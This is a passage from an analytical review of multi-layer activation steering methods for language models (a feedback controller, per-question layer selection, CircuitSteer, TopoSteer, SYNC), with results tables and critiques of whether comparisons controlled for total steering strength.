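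Suppose the gap starts at 1 and every layer adds 0.1 to it. With $K_p = 0.5$ and no other terms, the gap falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and approaches 0.2, where the correction of 0.1 only offsets what the next layer adds. With $K_i = 0.1$ as well, the gap falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09, overshoots to about −0.16, and returns to zero. The accumulated sum then supplies the correction of 0.1 still needed at every layer.

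In this example, the gap takes 14 layers to settle within 0.02 of zero, which is a large share of the layers in a small language model. The integral term also can't remove a disturbance in a direction that the next layer doesn't pass on, because no added vector can cancel it there.

The feedback happens only while researchers compute the vectors. The error is an average over training prompts, so every later prompt gets the same vectors, regardless of how the layers process it.

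Nguyen and colleagues tested the controller by having two models continue 1,000 text openings from a dataset made for studying toxic output. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations according to a trained classifier and a language model acting as judge.

| Steering | Gemma2-2B, classifier | Gemma2-2B, judge | Llama3-8B, classifier | Llama3-8B, judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.17 | 13.42 | 5.80 | 15.00 |
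| Mean-AcT, vectors measured separately | 1.12 | 5.20 | 1.78 | 6.56 |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 0.68 | 3.23 | 1.21 | 5.09 |
| Mean-AcT with the controller | 0.51 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 4.36 |

Sequential estimation lowered toxicity more than separate estimation did on all four measures. Double counting alone wouldn't explain this, since the separately measured vectors should add up to the larger push. Sequential estimation also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text slightly more, to 14.92 instead of 14.53 in Gemma and to 9.83 instead of 9.36 in Llama, so it behaved like the stronger intervention on both toxicity and perplexity. With a related method, Linear-AcT, sequential estimation helped less, and the classifier's toxicity score for Gemma rose slightly, from 0.95% to 1.00%.

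The controller reduced toxicity about eightfold according to the classifier, but only 3.4- to 4.6-fold according to the judge. Its advantage over plain sequential estimation is less certain, because the reported error ranges overlap in all four columns. The integral term may also help simply by adding more steering. In Gemma, toxicity fell sharply as $K_i$ rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off, while a small derivative term prevented instability at high $K_i$.

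In an image generator, the controller similarly produced a stronger cyberpunk or steampunk style than Mean-AcT at medium strengths, but matched the requested content slightly less well. Both experiments compared ways of computing a series of vectors. Neither included a single-layer edit of equal total strength, so they don't show whether a series works better than one vector.

### What would equal strength mean?

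Adding up the coefficients is the simplest measure, but the combined length of several vectors also depends on their directions. If $K$ vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$ with each other and each is multiplied by $s$, their sum has length

$$s\sqrt{K + K(K-1)\,c}$$

Three perpendicular steering vectors of length 1 have a combined length of 1.73, and three parallel ones have a combined length of 3. Dividing each of $K$ such vectors by $\sqrt{K}$ keeps the combined length at 1 if they are perpendicular, but leaves it above 1 if they point in similar directions.

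This formula ignores how the layers in between change each vector, and real steering vectors have different lengths at different layers. A fairer test might steer at one layer and at several, each at many strengths, and compare the effects where both reduce fluency by the same amount.

### Choosing layers for each question

Most multi-layer methods use the same layers for every prompt. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, choose the layers separately for each question. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B towards six traits, such as conscientiousness and a desire for allies, and tested each trait on 100 yes-or-no questions. The answer that fits the trait is "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others.

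Trying all 4,960 sets of three layers on each question would be slow and would require knowing the intended answer. On questions with room for improvement, steering at the three layers that worked best individually gave 93% to 100% of the best set's gain in Llama and 68% to 98% in Aya. This works partly because interactions between pairs of layers changed the probability by only a few thousandths.

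Nelwan and Wicaksono then trained a small network to predict the ranking from the text of the question, so the method can be used without knowing the answer. The table shows the change in the probability of the intended answer, in percentage points, averaged over the six traits, with every vector at full strength.

| Layers edited | Llama | Aya |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One, predicted for each question | +9.4 | about +1.8 |
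| Three, predicted for each question | +16.7 | +3.2 |
| The same three for every question of a trait | +4.4 | +2.4 |
| All 32 | −26.2 | −0.4 |

The fixed set of three did worse even though the researchers chose it using the test answers. Aya had less to gain, because it already gave the intended answer with at least 99% probability on 80% of its questions.

Steering at three layers worked better than steering at one in both models, but at full strength it also added three vectors instead of one. Nelwan and Wicaksono repeated the tests with each vector divided by $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of steered layers. This lowered the three-layer gain in Llama by about a quarter, to roughly 12 points. The one-layer gain stayed at 9.4 points because its divisor is 1, so more than half of the three-layer advantage disappeared.

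The strengths still weren't equal, because the vectors in Llama's middle layers have an average cosine similarity of 0.65. Three of them divided by $\sqrt{3}$ have a combined length about 1.5 times that of a single vector. A single vector multiplied by 1.5 might have closed the remaining gap, but the study didn't vary strength and the number of layers independently.

Part of the benefit of choosing layers for each question comes from matching them to the intended answer, "Yes" or "No". For one trait in Llama, the best layers for each question raised the intended answer by 33.0 points. The best layers from another question with the same intended answer raised it by 30.0 points, and those from a question with the opposite answer raised it by 13.0. Matching layers to the specific question still helped for every trait, but yes-or-no questions may overstate how much it would help in open-ended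 text, which has no single intended answer.

### Why all 32 layers can fail or seem to succeed

The effect of steering every layer varies widely between questions. On one question about consciousness, it raised the intended "Yes" in Llama from 0% to 99%, while steering the best three layers raised it to only 56%. On a question to Aya about gaining influence, it raised the intended answer only from 0% to 1%, while steering three predicted layers raised it to 91%. Nelwan and Wicaksono chose these examples from questions where steering the predicted layers changed the answer, so they aren't typical.

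Llama's results may look uneven because steering every layer at full strength pushed the model towards "Yes" in general, and so appeared to succeed when "Yes" was the intended answer. For five of the six traits, the average probability of the intended answer after this steering was between 50.0% and 50.5%, about what a model that always answered "Yes" would score on questions split evenly between the two answers. In the published full-strength examples, all five intended "Yes" answers reached at least 99%, while the one intended "No" fell from 15% to 7%.

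Dividing each vector by $\sqrt{32}$ raised Llama's average from −26.2 to +9.2, close to the gain from one well-chosen layer. At full strength, Llama's written explanations became incoherent for several traits, in one case turning into a row of exclamation marks. They mostly stayed fluent with the scaled-down vectors.

In Aya, the average effect of steering at all 32 layers stayed near zero at both strengths. One explanation is that different layers pushed the answer in opposite directions. On one question, adding vectors at layers 14, 15 and 16 raised the intended answer from 25% to 88%, but adding them at layers 18, 19 and 24 lowered it to 4%.

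The damage to fluency also depended on strength. At full strength, steering Llama on the desire for allies at the same three layers for every question raised the perplexity of its explanations by about 160 points, and steering at four layers raised it by 810. With the reduced vectors, both increases were 7 points. Nelwan and Wicaksono argue that a steering vector's direction matters more than its size. Their claim fits the wrong answers better than the collapsed text, which mostly disappeared when they reduced the vectors' size and kept their directions.

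They also tested a rule that adds predicted layers one at a time and stops when the next one brings almost no improvement. It used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya, and cut the average rise in Llama's perplexity from 9.4 to 5.6. But it also cut the gain for the desire for allies from 15.9 to 10.6 points.

### CircuitSteer and vectors that point the same way

If vectors at different layers can work against each other, it might help to choose ones that work together. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoder features from four layers of Gemma-2-2B and five of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

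They link a feature at one of these layers to a feature at the next if both are active on the same text and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. That threshold is well above chance for vectors with this many dimensions, but directions that just meet it are still nearly perpendicular. They then compare prompts that show the behaviour with prompts that don't, and keep the 30 links most specific to it. At each layer, the steering vector is the average direction of the features in those links, and one coefficient sets the strength at all the layers.

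CircuitSteer was compared with eight other methods, including prompting, single-layer steering and adding ordinary difference vectors at the last three layers. The tests on each model covered anger, sycophancy and two kinds of toxic text. Each method was tried at a range of strengths, and the reported result is the largest effect it achieved with perplexity below 1.5 times the normal value.

CircuitSteer was the only method to produce a measurable reduction within that limit in all eight cases, but its reduction was the largest in only three. Inference-time intervention, which edits the outputs of 20 attention heads, produced the largest reduction in four cases but had no acceptable setting in three others. On harmless prompts, CircuitSteer raised Gemma's median perplexity from 27.5 to 30.4, while single-layer steering at the same coefficient raised it to at least 41.8.

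The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter, keeping the coefficient fixed within each model. The table gives the reduction in each behaviour. A dash means the text failed the perplexity test.

| Version | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, toxicity | Gemma, sycophancy | Llama, sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.128 |
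| One middle layer only | 0.057 | 0.090 | – | 0.193 |
| No alignment requirement | 0.088 | 0.073 | – | 0.093 |

Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that alignment and several layers are both necessary for effective steering. Their sycophancy results in Gemma support this, since only the full method produced acceptable text. But removing the alignment requirement improved Gemma's toxicity result, and in Llama, steering at one layer worked as well as steering at five on toxicity and better on sycophancy. The single-layer version also added less in total, so greater steering strength can't explain how well it did in Llama.

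The perplexity limit could also miss repetitive text. Such text is easy to predict, so very low perplexity can be a sign of repetition, but the test rejected text only below 0.01 times the normal value. All three versions in the column for Llama and toxicity passed at 0.11 or 0.12 times the normal value.

Adding ordinary difference vectors at the layers CircuitSteer uses damaged fluency and did little to reduce the behaviours, so the number of layers doesn't explain the whole advantage. However, this comparison doesn't match the total steering strength of the two methods.

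A test on the larger Qwen3.5-27B gives better evidence for using several layers. With ordinary difference vectors, single-layer steering reduced toxicity by 0.122 at a coefficient of −1 and by 0.209 at −4, where the effect was levelling off. Steering several layers at −1 reduced it by 0.241. If "several" meant two or three layers, as in the smaller models, the total coefficient was smaller in magnitude than the −4 used at one layer. This suggests that steering harder at one layer can't always replace steering at several, though the test doesn't fully compare them at equal strength, because the vectors may have had different lengths and the paper reports perplexity only for CircuitSteer.

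### TopoSteer and the spread of examples

CircuitSteer uses autoencoder features, while TopoSteer (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind the feedback controller) chooses layers using only the examples that produce the steering vectors. Each pair of examples, one with the behaviour and one without, gives a difference in activations at every layer. A layer's steering vector is the average of these differences, and TopoSteer scores the layer by how widely they are spread.

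To score each layer, the researchers put the activations on a common scale and treat each difference as a point. They then find the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of lines connecting all the points, and calculate its total length. Layers with longer trees rank higher.

LayerNavigator, the main existing method, gives higher scores to layers where the two classes are easy to separate and the differences point in a consistent direction. TopoSteer gives higher scores to layers where the examples are more spread out, which can seem backwards because widely spread examples should be harder to represent with one average. The TopoSteer paper proves that spreading the examples out while keeping the class averages fixed raises TopoSteer's score and lowers LayerNavigator's separation score. This explains why the methods can disagree, but it doesn't show which layers will steer better.

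They tested both on five Llama and Qwen models, using the same kind of yes-or-no trait questions. One version of TopoSteer first scales every difference to length 1, so that only its direction matters. The table gives the average probability of the intended answer across the five models. Without steering, this average was 75.3%.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
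| Random layers | 76.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| TopoSteer, main version | 78.0 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
| TopoSteer, length-1 version | 79.2 | 83.1 | 82.2 |

The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four, but those counts match the results for the length-1 version. The main version won seven, tied one and lost seven.

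Most of the length-1 version's lead also comes from Qwen2.5-3B. For conscientiousness in that model, the length-1 version chose the last three layers and reached 84.9%, while LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%. An edit that late passes through few or no further layers, so the result may not hold for answers longer than one word.

Nelwan and Wicaksono's per-question method averaged 81.3% in these models, compared with 78.9% for the main version of TopoSteer. It produced slightly higher perplexity (14.5 against 13.8) and took about twice as long. The length-1 version of TopoSteer wasn't in that comparison, but it averaged 81.5% over one, two and three layers, so it may work about as well as the per-question method with less compute.

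Every chosen layer received its vector at full strength, so adding a second or third layer also increased the total steering strength. Any benefit from using two layers instead of one could have come from that increase. Adding the third layer lowered the average for both LayerNavigator and the length-1 version, so more total strength isn't always better.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues also tried a sequential version that adds one layer at a time, recomputing the vectors and scores before choosing the next. The length-1 version's average fell slightly, to 82.5% with two layers and 81.4% with three. This doesn't contradict the toxicity results, because the two procedures measure different things. Here, both sets of examples pass through the steered model, so much of the earlier vector should cancel out of the new difference between them. The procedure therefore doesn't measure how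 much of the original gap is left.

### Several behaviours at once

A researcher who wants to steer several behaviours can merge their vectors and add the result at one layer, or add each vector at a different layer. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots compared these options in 2024. According to the summary of their findings in *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026), eight ways of merging vectors all steered less reliably than the individual vectors, and some suppressed a behaviour or made the model produce nonsense. Adding each vector at its own layer worked better.

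Later results were more favourable to merging. Adding two steering vectors trained with a method called BiPO could preserve both behaviours and even strengthen them, though the tests covered only pairs. Summing many vectors can steer the model too strongly, so a 2026 method called BILLY averages them instead.

Wicaksana and colleagues tested larger combinations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B. One combined four risky traits, such as seeking power and seeking wealth, and the other evil, hallucination and sycophancy. They varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how much a five-point behaviour score rose per unit of strength. Testing the seven traits in two models, with two ways of making the vectors, gave 28 results.

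Steering each behaviour at its own layer worked better than adding an averaged vector at one layer in 17 of the 28 cases, 11 of 14 in Llama but only 6 of 14 in Mistral. However, averaging four vectors cuts each to a quarter of its strength, while a vector added at its own layer keeps its full strength. The weak results for averaging in Llama could therefore come from this dilution as well as from the interference between behaviours that Wicaksana and colleagues propose. Adding the sum of the vectors at one layer would be a fairer comparison because it would keep each vector at full strength.

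The choice of layers may also have made the separate vectors less effective in Mistral. A search picked layers 0, 1, 2 and 8 for the four risky traits based on how well each layer distinguished the behaviours, but early layers aren't necessarily the best ones to steer.

### SYNC and the effect of steering the prompt

SYNC, the method of Wicaksana and colleagues, changes which layer each behaviour's vector is assigned to as the model writes. At each new token, it compares the recent activations at every layer with each behaviour's vector and subtracts the usual similarity for that layer and behaviour. It then checks which behaviour stands out most from the others. Each behaviour gets its own layer. For example, the power-seeking vector might go to layer 20 for one token and layer 9 for a later one.

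SYNC had the strongest effect in 21 of the 28 cases, and its lead over both other methods was statistically significant in 15. With untrained vectors in Llama, SYNC raised the four risky traits by an average of 0.225 points per unit of strength, compared with 0.096 for fixed separate layers and 0.016 for the averaged vector. Over the whole range of strengths, 0.225 corresponds to about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. For sycophancy, another method did better than SYNC in both models with both kinds of vector.

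For the risky traits, most of the improvement over ordinary fixed layers came from steering the prompt, not from changing layers during generation. While the model reads the prompt, SYNC also adds the average of all the behaviours' vectors at every layer and prompt token, sometimes with less strength towards the end of the prompt. Wicaksana and colleagues tested a version that kept this step but used fixed layers during generation. Compared with that version, choosing layers dynamically gave a statistically significant gain in only one of four combinations of model and vector type.

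The improvement therefore comes mostly from a merged vector, although SYNC is meant to avoid the interference that merging supposedly causes. Merging may be less of a problem when the merged vector is applied at every layer and prompt token, or the much larger total intervention may compensate for the interference.

The fixed-layer method adds one vector per behaviour at each new token and doesn't steer the prompt, so the two methods differ greatly in total strength. Wicaksana and colleagues scored the behaviours but not the fluency of the text, so it's hard to judge how much the extra strength harmed fluency. Their results support steering the prompt as well as the response, but they don't show that steering several layers would work better than steering one layer just as strongly over the same tokens.
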